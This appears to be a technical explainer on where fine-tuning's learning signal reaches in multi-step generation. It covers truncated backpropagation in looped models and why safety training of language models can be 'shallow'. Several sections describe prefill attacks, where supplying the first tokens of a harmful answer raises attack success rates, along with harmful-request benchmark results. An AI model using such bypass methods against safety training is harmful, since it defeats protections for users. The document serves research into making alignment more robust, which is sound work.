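# Locality of Optimization Pressure in Fine-Tuning: Which Behaviours Training Changes and Which It Leaves Alone

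## How fine-tuning acts on a process made of many steps

Fine-tuning means training a generative model further after its main training, usually on much less data, so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or draws in a preferred style. Large language models, which write text, and diffusion models, which make images, both build each output through a long chain of small steps. Fine-tuning gives some of these steps a strong learning signal and others almost none, and where the signal is weak, the model's behaviour may stay as the main training left it. The phrase "locality of optimization pressure" refers to this unevenness. It matters for safety because a model can look safe in ordinary tests even if fine-tuning changed only the first few words of its answers.

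Pretraining is the main training, on huge amounts of text or images. A base model has been pretrained but has had no safety or preference fine-tuning. An aligned model is that same model after fine-tuning meant to make it safe and helpful. The generative process is the sequence of steps by which either model produces a single output.

### Writing by tokens, drawing by denoising

A language model works on tokens, units of text about the size of a word or a piece of one. Each new token depends on a context, which in language modelling means the tokens that precede it, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. The network reads the prompt and everything written so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole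 reply y, made of T tokens, is therefore a product:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The prompt is part of the context at every step. Each token the model writes is added to that context for all later tokens, so a reply that opens with an apology is likely to continue quite differently from one that opens with "Sure".

When a diffusion model is trained, a forward process adds a little random noise to a real image at each of T steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse this. To make a new image, a program draws pure noise and applies the learned reverse step repeatedly until a clean image remains (*Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, 2026). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this progression as coarse to fine, with rough structure appearing first and detail later. Errors in composition and errors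 in texture therefore tend to arise at different steps.

One network does all the denoising, taking the noisy image and the step number as inputs. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a training loop that draws an image and then picks a step at random, so every step is trained. Pretraining a language model also covers every step, because every token of a document is a target, but fine-tuning often doesn't.

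### What the training signal is

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's outputs get closer to what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, where the weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An optimiser moves every weight a small distance in the opposite direction, then computes a new gradient and repeats. For a reply of many tokens, taking the logarithm turns the product above into a sum, and the gradient splits in the same way:

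∇ log P(y) = ∇ log P(y₁) + ∇ log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + ∇ log P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The gradient has one term per token, and some may be large while others are close to zero. The reach of the gradient is the set of steps whose learning signal is not negligible.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies a prompt and a good reply, and the loss is the sum of −log P over the tokens of that reply, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update, in which every position in the reply has its own target. In safety training, the prompt is a harmful request and the reply is a refusal.

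Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole replies, so no token has a target of its own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a recipe that begins with supervised fine-tuning. People then rank the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning uses those rankings to adjust the model further. In the standard form, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the human preferences and gives each reply a single score. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. RLHF is now one stage among several, and Lambert describes current recipes that add large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

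*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. If g(y) is the change in log P(y) since the start of training, the loss is −log σ(β × [g(preferred) − g(rejected)]), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that the trainer sets. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Lambert points out that in practice both replies can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

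The penalty in RLHF is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as p puts probability where q puts little. Swapping p and q generally changes the result. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) use the divergence to compare an aligned model with its base model. They give both models the same preceding text and compute the divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. This per-token KL divergence shows where in a reply the two models differ.

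### Four ways a signal fails to reach a step

Engineers sometimes block part of the learning signal on purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, they usually leave the user's prompt out of the loss so that the model trains on answering questions rather than predicting them. Lambert also describes a stricter option for long conversations, in which the model trains only on the final reply and its earlier replies serve as context. With image generators, engineers often cut the signal to save memory. Carrying a gradient from the finished picture back through every denoising step requires storing or recomputing each step's intermediate results, so a trainer may use a truncated gradient, which runs back through only the last K steps. Trainers usually truncate the gradient with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the learning signal from passing back.

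Even an uncut gradient can be zero at a step if the outcome no longer depends on what happens there. Suppose a judge scores a reply for harm and the first sentence settles the score. The choice of the fiftieth token, which comes later, doesn't change the score, so the score provides no basis for making one token likelier than another. Young (2026) states this as a theorem in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* A position's contribution to the gradient of expected harm equals the covariance, over the choice of token there, between the expected harm after that token and the gradient of the token's log-probability. Past the harm horizon, the position after which the harmfulness of the whole output is settled, the expected harm no longer varies with the choice of token, so the covariance is zero.

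Supervised training does not have that problem, because it sets a target at every position, whether or not the position affects harm. But its push is weak where the model already predicts the target. When the model gives the correct token probability p, the push on that token's raw score is 1 − p, so a token at probability 0.02 gets a push of 0.98 and a token at 0.98 gets a push of 0.02. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that refusals fit this pattern, since a base model can continue a refusal with fair confidence once the first words are in place. They use the term "autoregressive consistency" for the tendency to continue whatever kind of response has begun.

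Some situations never come up in training, though there may be plenty to learn in them, unlike those where the outcome is settled. Qi, Panda and colleagues observe that people who write example replies do not naturally write one that starts by helping with a harmful request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning does not fill this gap on its own, because the model generates the replies that are scored. Once nearly all of them open with a refusal, harmful openings are too rare to be penalized much.

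Several of these causes can apply in the same training run, and a token's position may not show which ones do. The fiftieth token of a refusal is probably one that the base model predicts well and that no longer affects the harm score. But if a reply began by complying, safety training may never have produced the text that its fiftieth token belongs to, so extra training on complete refusals would not directly affect how the model predicts that token.

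None of the four causes guarantees that behaviour at the step stays the same. A language model uses the same weights for every token, and a diffusion model uses the same weights at every noise level. The optimiser adds up the contributions from all steps and updates these shared weights once, so an update that came entirely from the first token can change the probabilities at the five-hundredth, for better or worse. Behaviour at a step that contributed no gradient may therefore still have changed, and showing that it didn't requires either measurements or an extra assumption. Young's calculation of how far each position ends up from the base model, for example, treats the positions as if they had separate parameters.

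### A two-step example

Fine-tuning can greatly reduce harm from a two-step process by changing only the first step. For example, a base model given a harmful request might start to comply with probability 0.70 and otherwise refuse, which is harmless. Once it has started, it finishes harmfully with probability 0.95, so the probability of a harmful reply is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of a harmful reply falls to 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, a seventyfold reduction.

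In a forced opening, also called a prefill, someone other than the model supplies the first tokens of the reply. This skips the first step, so harm depends only on the second.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to comply | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Finishes harmfully, once started | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total harm, model chooses its own start | 0.665 | 0.0095 |
| Harm with a forced opening | 0.95 | 0.95 |

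The KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is about 1.14 at the first step (using natural logarithms) and exactly zero at the second. Qi, Panda and colleagues call safety training with a profile like this shallow, meaning that it changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens.

Total harm alone does not show the difference. A model that started with probability 0.10 and finished with probability 0.095 would also have a total of 0.0095, but forcing the opening would raise its harm only to 0.095, a tenth of the figure for the aligned model in the table.

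The example stipulates that training leaves the second probability alone, and ordinary gradient descent comes close to doing this, even though lowering either probability would reduce harm. If each probability has its own adjustable raw score and training minimises total harm directly, with nothing cut, the initial gradient is about 0.20 for the first score, six times the 0.033 for the second. The second gradient is smaller because a probability of 0.95 is close to 1 and changes little when its score changes. As the first probability falls, the model reaches the second step less often, so the second gradient shrinks further. By the time the first probability has reached 0.01, the second has fallen only from 0.95 to about 0.92, which the example rounds to no change. Young's harm information, which measures how much of the variation in final harm the token at each position resolves, captures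 the same imbalance. The example omits weight sharing, so its two scores move independently, unlike those of a real network.

### Measuring harm in real models

Much of the work on shallow alignment uses HEx-PHI, a benchmark that comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It contains 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their usage policies. In that study, the language model GPT-4 received the policy, the instruction, the reply and a scoring guide, and rated the reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The study's harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

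The 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues follows the same procedure but uses two names for the share of test requests that yield a harmful output. It is called the harmfulness rate when there is no attack and the attack success rate when there is one, such as a forced opening. An attack success rate depends on the attack, the set of requests and the judge, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. In the two-step example, the aligned model has a harmfulness rate of 0.95% and an attack success rate of 95%.

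## The theory of truncated gradients, and how much they lose

In the two-step example, the second step got a weak signal even though the trainer cut nothing. Truncation removes signal by design, and we can use the chain rule of calculus to work out exactly what is lost. Most of the theory comes from work on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state (a list of numbers) from each item to the next.

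### The gradient as a sum over steps

Suppose a process runs for T steps. Each step computes a new state from the previous one with the same function and the same weights θ, so s_t = F(s_t₋₁, θ), and a loss L scores only the final state s_T. A small change to θ alters what happens at every step, and each alteration then passes through all the later steps before it reaches the loss. The full gradient g adds up these effects:

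g = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T₋₁

Here c_j is the contribution of the step that lies j places before the last one. It is a product:

c_j = (∂L/∂s_T) × J_T × J_T₋₁ × … × J_T₋ⱼ₊₁ × D_T₋ⱼ

D_t is the direct effect of θ on s_t with the previous state held constant. J_t is the Jacobian of step t, a table of how strongly each number in s_t responds to each number in s_t₋₁. The last step's contribution contains no Jacobians, and the first step's contains T − 1. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio used this form in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) to explain why recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant events.

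Backpropagation through time computes the terms in reverse order. It starts with ∂L/∂s_T and multiplies by one more Jacobian for each step it goes back. The running product is the backward signal, and multiplying it by D at any step gives that step's contribution. Truncated backpropagation through time goes back only K steps, so it keeps c₀ to c_K₋₁ and drops the rest. The process still runs all T steps, and a stop-gradient on the state that enters the last K steps is enough to truncate the gradient.

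All of this assumes that each state varies smoothly with the one before. Denoising steps meet that condition, but picking a token is a discrete choice, so training on sampled replies instead uses the log-probability gradient from the previous section.

### Why the bias favours recent steps

Truncation always drops the terms furthest from the loss. The resulting error doesn't average out over many examples, as random noise in a gradient does, because the same terms are missing from every example. Training therefore reinforces changes that improve the outcome through the last K steps, even if they worsen it through earlier steps.

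Truncation can reverse the direction of learning. In *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, Tallec and Ollivier (2017) built a row of 23 units in which each unit's new state mixes its own old state with that of its right-hand neighbour. One adjustable number feeds the ten leftmost units positively and the other 13 negatively, and training tries to bring the leftmost unit to a target value. The positive influence reaches that unit first because it starts closer, but the negative influence outweighs it in the long run. Tallec and Ollivier compare this to choosing the daily dose of a drug whose effects appear after different delays.

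Truncated training diverged with truncation lengths of 10 and 100, and converged only at 200. A length of 100 is too short even for 23 units because the method cuts the sequence into stretches of that length and backpropagates losses near the start of each stretch through only a few steps. The gradients from those losses therefore reflect mostly the positive influence. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because the steps are smaller but still go in the wrong direction.

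Standard convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of updating weights from random batches of data, assume that the gradient estimate is correct on average. A truncated gradient generally isn't, and no fixed truncation length K guarantees a small error, because the error depends on weights that training keeps changing. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (Aicher, Foti and Fox, 2019) tested a network that had to reproduce ten symbols after a delay. The network never learned the task with K = 5 and learned it slowly with K = 30. The K needed for a given accuracy also rose during training, because the backward signal faded quickly at first and reached further once the network had learned to remember.

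### The geometric rule

A process whose state is a single number shows how the loss depends on K. Let s_t = ρ × s_t₋₁ + θ, where ρ is a constant. Every Jacobian is then ρ and every direct effect is 1, so apart from a common factor the contributions are 1, ρ, ρ², and so on. All T of them add up to (1 − ρ^T) / (1 − ρ), and the dropped ones add up to (ρ^K − ρ^T) / (1 − ρ). Dividing the second sum by the first gives the lost gradient:

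lost gradient = (ρ^K − ρ^T) / (1 − ρ^T)

If ρ is below 1 and T is much larger than K, the terms in ρ^T are negligible and the fraction of the gradient lost is about ρ^K. Keeping four steps loses about 41% of the gradient when ρ = 0.8 and about 1.5% when ρ = 0.35. To lose less than 1%, training must keep 21 steps when ρ = 0.8 and five when ρ = 0.35.

In a real network the contributions are vectors that can point in different directions, so the rule is only approximate. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (Merin, 2026) gives a range for long chains in which contributions shrink by a factor of ρ per step and no two point against each other. In such chains, the lost gradient is within a factor of √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) of ρ^K. At ρ = 0.85 that factor is about 3.5, so the range is quite loose.

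The Jacobians determine whether the signal shrinks. Pascanu and colleagues proved that distant contributions vanish exponentially if every Jacobian shrinks its input by at least some fixed factor. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a network that satisfies it cannot retain information for long.

Aicher and colleagues relax it. They assume only that, beyond some distance τ, the average size of the backward signal falls by at least a factor β < 1 per step. Individual sequences may break the pattern. If φ_τ is the size of the signal τ steps back and M is a ceiling on the direct effect of the weights at any step, then for K of at least τ:

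bias ≤ M × E[φ_τ] × β^(K − τ) / (1 − β)

The bound applies to the average gradient and comes from summing the dropped contributions as a geometric series. Dividing the bias by the size of the full average gradient gives the relative bias δ. By a second theorem, if the loss is smooth, the noise is bounded and δ stays below 1 throughout training, then SGD still converges towards a point where the gradient is zero, but the guaranteed bound on the squared gradient is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − δ). A relative bias of 0.5 doubles the bound, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Once δ reaches 1, the theorem no longer applies, and the truncated gradient may point the wrong way.

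Aicher and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that periodically estimates β and picks the smallest K that keeps the estimated δ under a chosen tolerance. The method did about as well as the best fixed K, or better, on the copying task and two language-modelling datasets. It worked poorly for larger networks trained without regularisation (penalties or noise that restrain the weights), because a few slowly fading directions in the signal pushed the estimate of β close to 1 or above it, which made the recommended K impractically large.

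### Removing the bias with random cuts

Tallec and Ollivier remove the bias by cutting at random places and compensating for the cuts. At each step back, the algorithm stops with probability c. If it continues, it multiplies the backward signal by 1 / (1 − c). With c = 0.1, the signal survives ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and is then about 2.9 times too large, so its average is the same as it would be without cuts. Without the multiplier, random cuts would still favour recent steps, because the signal is more likely to survive a few steps than many.

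The correction makes the gradient estimate noisier. With a constant c the multipliers grow exponentially, so Tallec and Ollivier slow the growth by making a cut less likely the longer the algorithm has gone without one. The correction was decisive on the 23-unit problem, which was designed to break truncation. Their method converged in all five runs there, with an average length of about 16. The correction made only a small difference on a standard test of predicting English text character by character, where their method reached 1.40 bits per character, against 1.43 for ordinary truncation.

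### How much real models lose

Looped transformers allow a direct test of the theory. These language models apply the same block of layers several times to their hidden state before predicting a token, so the steps here are loops within one prediction, not the tokens of a reply. To save memory, trainers often backpropagate through only the last few loops. Huginn's developers, for instance, chose the last eight.

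Merin measured the lost gradient in nine looped models, seven published and two converted from an ordinary model, SmolLM2. A single full backward pass gives the figure for every K. With the trained weights held constant, the method records the backward signal at each loop and multiplies it by that loop's direct dependence on the weights to get the loop's contribution, c_j. Adding up the contributions, starting from the earliest loop, gives the part of the gradient dropped at each K. The lost gradient is the size of this part divided by the size of the full gradient. The figures below are medians over texts the models had not trained on.

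| Model | Loops run | ρ | Lost at K = 1 | Lost at K = 2 | Lost at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32 | 0.88 | 90% | 80% | 62% |
| Parcae-140m | 32 | 0.83 | 82% | 68% | 44% |
| SmolLM2, converted | 8 | 0.35 | 30% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 1.88 | 92% | 81% | 0% (keeps all loops) |

For Huginn, ρ^K predicts losses of 88%, 77% and 59%, close to the measured ones. The rule becomes less accurate as the number of loops grows. Merin fits ρ to the whole chain, and the signal fades more slowly far from the output, so adding loops raises ρ. The amount of gradient actually lost hardly changes, because the contributions near the output dominate it. On a larger Parcae model run for 64 loops, the rule predicted a loss of 68% at K = 4, but the measured loss was 46%.

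Ouro's backward signal grows as it travels back, roughly fourfold across the last loop and by 20–40% across each earlier one. The earliest loops therefore contribute the most to the gradient, and keeping only two of the four loses 81% of it. Merin did not train Ouro with truncation, so we can't tell from this study how much truncation would hurt its performance. One possible reason for the growth is that Ouro receives its input only once, whereas the other looped models receive it again at every loop. If Ouro's loops damped everything that passed through them, they would erase the prompt. Merin did not test this explanation, and it would not account for growth as fast as a factor of 1.88 per loop.

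The share of the gradient lost to truncation also fell during fine-tuning on three of the four models that Merin followed. The drop was 7 to 22 percentage points after 300 steps of training on school mathematics problems with full backpropagation. On Parcae-140m, the share fell from 80% to 61% at K = 1 and from 41% to 22% at K = 4, measured on problems outside the training set. For these three models, a measurement taken before fine-tuning therefore overstates what truncation removes later. In the copying task of Aicher and colleagues, however, the required K rose during training, so the loss from truncation doesn't seem to change in the same direction in every case.

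### What the loss costs in training

Truncation can discard much of the gradient without losing much of the learning. Merin measured how much of the benefit of training the loop disappears when training uses only the last K loops. On Parcae-140m, keeping one of 32 loops discarded 82% of the gradient but only 22% of the benefit. Keeping four discarded 44% of the gradient and about 2% of the benefit. On the converted SmolLM2, keeping one loop lost about 1% of the benefit.

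In a small test, measuring the lost gradient did not improve predictions of the truncation penalty for new models. Merin fitted a curve relating the lost gradient to the penalty on Parcae and used it to predict the penalty for two other models before training them. Its average error was 0.037, compared with 0.036 from assuming, without measuring the lost gradient, that each model would have the same penalty as Parcae at the same K. The test covered only six settings, too few to detect a modest advantage. A rule based on K alone also cannot explain why the penalty at K = 1 was 16% for one model and 29% for the other.

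The direction of a truncated gradient may matter more than its size. The optimiser in these runs, Adam, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a truncated gradient that is merely smaller produces nearly the same update as the full one. This idea is still a guess, because Merin noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and a prediction curve based on direction did worse on the two new models than the curve based on size.

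Truncation also saves computation. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, trained nearly 600 looped models from scratch to test whether the saving makes up for the lost gradient. With the number of loops fixed at eight, they estimate that backpropagating through only the last two reaches the same loss with about a third less computation than full backpropagation. If the trainer can also choose the number of loops, truncation loses its advantage. Training with four loops and full backpropagation takes as much computation as training with eight loops and backpropagating through the last two, and the four-loop models predicted text better at all five model sizes.

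### A dropped term does not freeze a step

When truncation drops a step's contribution to the gradient, the update contains no information about how that step affected the outcome. The update still changes the step if it shares weights with other steps. The step would stay fixed only if it had its own weights, which would then receive no signal.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the truncated gradient as the exact gradient of the loss through the last K steps, with the state entering them treated as a constant. Training improves the late steps for the states they currently receive, and the earlier steps change as a side effect.

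That side effect can be substantial. Huang and colleagues trained looped models to use five loops and then ran them for 64. With full backpropagation, the extra loops raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25%. With a gradient through only the last two loops, perplexity rose by at most 2%, because the truncated training had taught the model to settle into a state that further loops barely change.

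A network can sometimes learn to use information from steps that the truncated gradient leaves out. In *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2017), also by Tallec and Ollivier, recurrent networks read up to 32 copies of one letter and then had to predict the same number of copies of another. An LSTM, one type of recurrent network, reached nearly the best possible score with a gradient that went back only 16 steps. The state it carried forward could still hold a count that began before the cut. A GRU, another type, did much worse with the same truncation, so this success is not reliable.

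The 23-unit example shows the harmful case. Its parameter acts at every step, so each truncated update also changed, for the worse, the distant influences that the gradient had left out. If truncation had frozen those influences, the system would not have diverged in that way.

In some cases, steps outside the gradient contribute very little. Xiong and colleagues doubled the number of loops without giving the added ones a gradient, and the loss changed by less than 0.007 nats (a unit of prediction error) in all 24 combinations of model size and data they compared. Doubling again did lower the loss every time. However, these models learned from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model whose early steps already work.

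Fine-tuning an image generator through only its last few denoising steps omits the gradient through the earlier steps, but that omission alone does not determine whether the composition of its images will stay the same, improve or get worse.

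## What reward training can teach after the outcome is settled

Even when the trainer truncates nothing, reward training gives no learning signal at steps where the outcome is already settled. In March 2026, Young applied this to safety training and concluded that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". The gradient formula behind that conclusion is sound but does not fully support it.

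### Harm as a running forecast

Young's objective is the RLHF objective with harm in place of reward. Training minimises

λ × E[Harm(y)] + KL(model ‖ base model)

where Harm(y) is a score from 0 to 1 for the finished reply and λ sets how much harm counts against staying close to the base model.

Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first t tokens, with the model writing the rest. Then h₀ is the model's average harm on that prompt, and after the last token h_t equals the reply's actual harm score. In the two-step example, h₀ is 0.665 for the base model. h_t rises to 0.95 if the model starts to comply and drops to 0 if it refuses.

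The forecasts form a martingale, meaning that each forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by probability. Here the initial forecast is h₀ = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.665. The innovation, Δ_t = h_t − h_t₋₁, is the change in the forecast when token t arrives. Starting to comply gives an innovation of +0.285, and refusing gives −0.665. Once the model has started to comply, finishing harmfully adds 0.05 and stopping short subtracts 0.95. The final harm equals h₀ plus the sum of the innovations.

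Each innovation averages to zero whatever came before it, so innovations at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Young defines harm information as the variance at one position:

I_t = E[Δ_t²], and Var(Harm) = I₁ + I₂ + … + I_T

For the base model, I₁ = 0.70 × 0.285² + 0.30 × 0.665², or about 0.190, and I₂ = 0.70 × (0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95²), or about 0.033. They sum to 0.223, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.665. The choice of whether to start therefore accounts for 85% of the variance in harm.

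### From the forecast to the gradient

The derivation begins with a standard identity of reinforcement learning, ∇E[Harm] = E[Harm(y) × ∇ log P(y)]. The harm is a constant plus a sum of innovations, and ∇ log P(y) is a sum with one term per token. Each of those terms, called a score function, gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely, and it averages to zero over the choice of token.

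Multiplying the two sums pairs every innovation with every score function, and almost all the pairs vanish. If the innovation comes from an earlier position than the score function, it is already fixed when the model draws the token, and the score function averages to zero. If it comes from a later position, the innovation itself averages to zero. Only the pairs from the same position remain:

∇E[Harm] = Σ_t E[Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | y₁ … y_t₋₁))]

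The covariance is over the choice of token t, and the average outside it is over the openings that the model itself writes. In the example, when the model starts, the score function for starting is 0.30 and h₁ is 0.95. When it refuses, they are −0.70 and 0. The covariance is therefore 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.20, which is the gradient given earlier for the first raw score.

The harm horizon is the smallest k for which the first k tokens determine the harm score exactly. Young proves that this condition is equivalent to harm information being zero at every position after k. The covariance is also zero at those positions, so only the KL penalty still acts there, pulling the model's predictions towards the base model's.

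When harm information is small but not zero, the gradient is small too. If G_t is the contribution of position t and F is a ceiling on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the token probabilities respond to the weights, then

‖G_t‖ ≤ √(I_t × F)

The table shows these quantities in the two-step example before and after training lowers the probability of starting.

| | Base model | After training |
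|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Probability of finishing, once started | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harm information, starting | 0.190 | 0.0089 |
| Harm information, finishing | 0.033 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient, starting | 0.20 | 0.0094 |
| Gradient, finishing | 0.033 | 0.0005 |
| Variance of harm, once started | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The gradient for finishing falls seventyfold, but the bound falls only about eightfold because it depends on the square root of harm information. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how fast the signal fades when the model stops reaching a step.

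### The difference between settled and rare

Training does not change the last row of the table. Once the model has started to comply, the outcome is exactly as uncertain as it was before training. The model would do less harm if it learned to stop at that point, but the signal for learning this has weakened because the model now starts to comply in 1 in 100 replies, down from 70 in 100.

Harm information averages over the model's own openings, so it cannot distinguish an outcome that only appears settled from one that is. The zero-gradient theorem covers only settled outcomes. Forced openings put the model in situations that are rare in training, where the outcome is usually not settled.

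Measurements by Qi and colleagues show how much a reply's opening determines whether the reply is harmful. Without a forced opening, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with one of five refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. If each reply is scored as either harmful or harmless, the variance for Llama was 0.215 with no forced opening, 0.137 after the least effective phrase and 0.021 after the most effective. So between a tenth and two-thirds of the variance remains after a refusal phrase in the base model, which is the starting point for safety training.

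The aligned versions of both models gave no harmful replies after any of the five phrases, so the outcome there is close to settled and training has little left to teach. The outcome is still open after the start of a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of such an answer, the aligned models' attack success rate rose with the number of tokens, from near zero to over 50%.

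Reward training rarely reaches that branch because, as Qi and colleagues point out, RLHF scores the model's own replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In the two-step example, the trained model starts and then stops safely in only one reply out of 2,000, so training has few chances to reinforce that behaviour.

Researchers in reinforcement learning theory had described this problem well before anyone applied the theory to safety training. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient for a system with a separate probability for each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The gradient for an action is the value of taking it multiplied by how often the system visits that state. If the system rarely visits a state, the gradient there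 can be tiny even when the system behaves badly in it.

The same work cites a 1959 theorem that a single policy can be optimal from every starting state. Maximising reward therefore does not inherently require trading off refusal at the start against recovery after a bad opening, although a real network may lack the capacity to do both in every case. A small gradient guarantees near-optimal behaviour only in proportion to how well training covers the states of interest. For the trained model in the example, perfecting the second step would reduce average harm by only 0.0095. With a forced opening, the same change would reduce average harm by 0.95, because the model would reach that step a hundred times as often.

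Related work shows how serious a vanishing reward signal can be in practice. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the reply and γ is the greatest sensitivity of the network's raw token scores to its weights. The bound holds however poor the average reward is, and a similar one holds for PPO, the algorithm most often used for RLHF at the time. Since harm information adds up to the variance of harm, Young's analysis in effect divides the quantity in this bound among the positions of the reply. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.47 to 0.10 during training.

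Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts for which nearly all the model's replies got about the same low score. Reinforcement learning improved replies to those prompts much less than replies to others. The Adam optimiser did not fix this, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and these prompts still contributed almost nothing to that gradient. Raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random did not fix it either.

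A short round of supervised training beforehand helped. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them. These were ordinary tasks such as question answering, so the figures do not carry over to safety training. But they show that a vanishing gradient can result from where training starts, and that a modest amount of supervised training can change that starting point.

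### Whether shallow alignment is the best solution

Young's stronger claim is that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, so more data or better optimisation would not change it. In the discussion, Young adds the condition that harm must have a short horizon. Taken literally, this condition is very demanding. A language model gives every token some probability, as Young notes, so harm has a horizon of k tokens only if nothing after token k affects the harm score in any possible continuation. A reply that opens with a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions would have to score as safe. A judge that reads the whole reply does not score that way, although a reward model might if it had learned to score mainly on the opening, a possibility Young lists among the limitations.

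Without an exact horizon, the argument depends on where training ends up, which is the point where the push against harm balances the KL penalty. If λ is small and each position has its own parameters, the KL divergence at position t is of order λ² × I_t at that point. If the token probabilities can also vary freely, the divergence is about λ² × I_t / 2, so the two-step model would diverge from its base 5.7 times as much at the start as at the finish.

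*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a matching pattern under a safety method in which the model assesses the request before producing a token that carries its decision. The KL divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. As Young's result would predict, the peak moved with the decision instead of staying at the first few tokens, though the study did not measure harm information itself.

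The assumption of weak pressure fits ordinary safety training poorly, since that training took Llama-2-7B's harmfulness rate from 68.6% to zero. For strong pressure, we can solve the two-step example exactly. The objective has a well-known minimum, found by multiplying each complete reply's base probability by exp(−λ × harm) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With λ at about 5.3, total harm is 0.0095, the same as for the shallow model in the earlier example.

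| | Shallow model | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting | 0.01 | 0.113 |
| Probability of finishing, once started | 0.95 | 0.084 |
| Total harm | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| Total KL divergence from the base model | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Harm with a forced opening | 0.95 | 0.084 |

The optimum is deeply aligned. It starts to comply fairly often but seldom finishes, and forcing it to begin by complying raises its harm to only 0.084. It stays closer to the base model than the shallow solution does because it keeps the harmless replies in which the base model starts to comply and then stops. Young expects deeper alignment to need a larger total KL divergence, but here it needs a smaller one.

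Reaching the second step rarely does not change the optimal choice there. The step's harm and its KL penalty both count toward the objective only when the model reaches it. If that happens 1% of the time, both are multiplied by 0.01, and the best choice stays the same. Young's exact formula for positions before the horizon likewise multiplies each token's base probability by exp(−λ × h_t), however rarely the model reaches that position.

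Rare visits slow training. Gradient descent first cuts the probability of starting, which slows its progress on finishing. The KL penalty then keeps the probability of starting above zero, so the second step continues to improve, and both gradients vanish only at the deep solution. Shallow alignment is therefore a temporary stage in this example, but a run that stops early would leave the model there. Training on sampled replies would make the later stage slower still, because the few useful samples would be mixed with a lot of noise.

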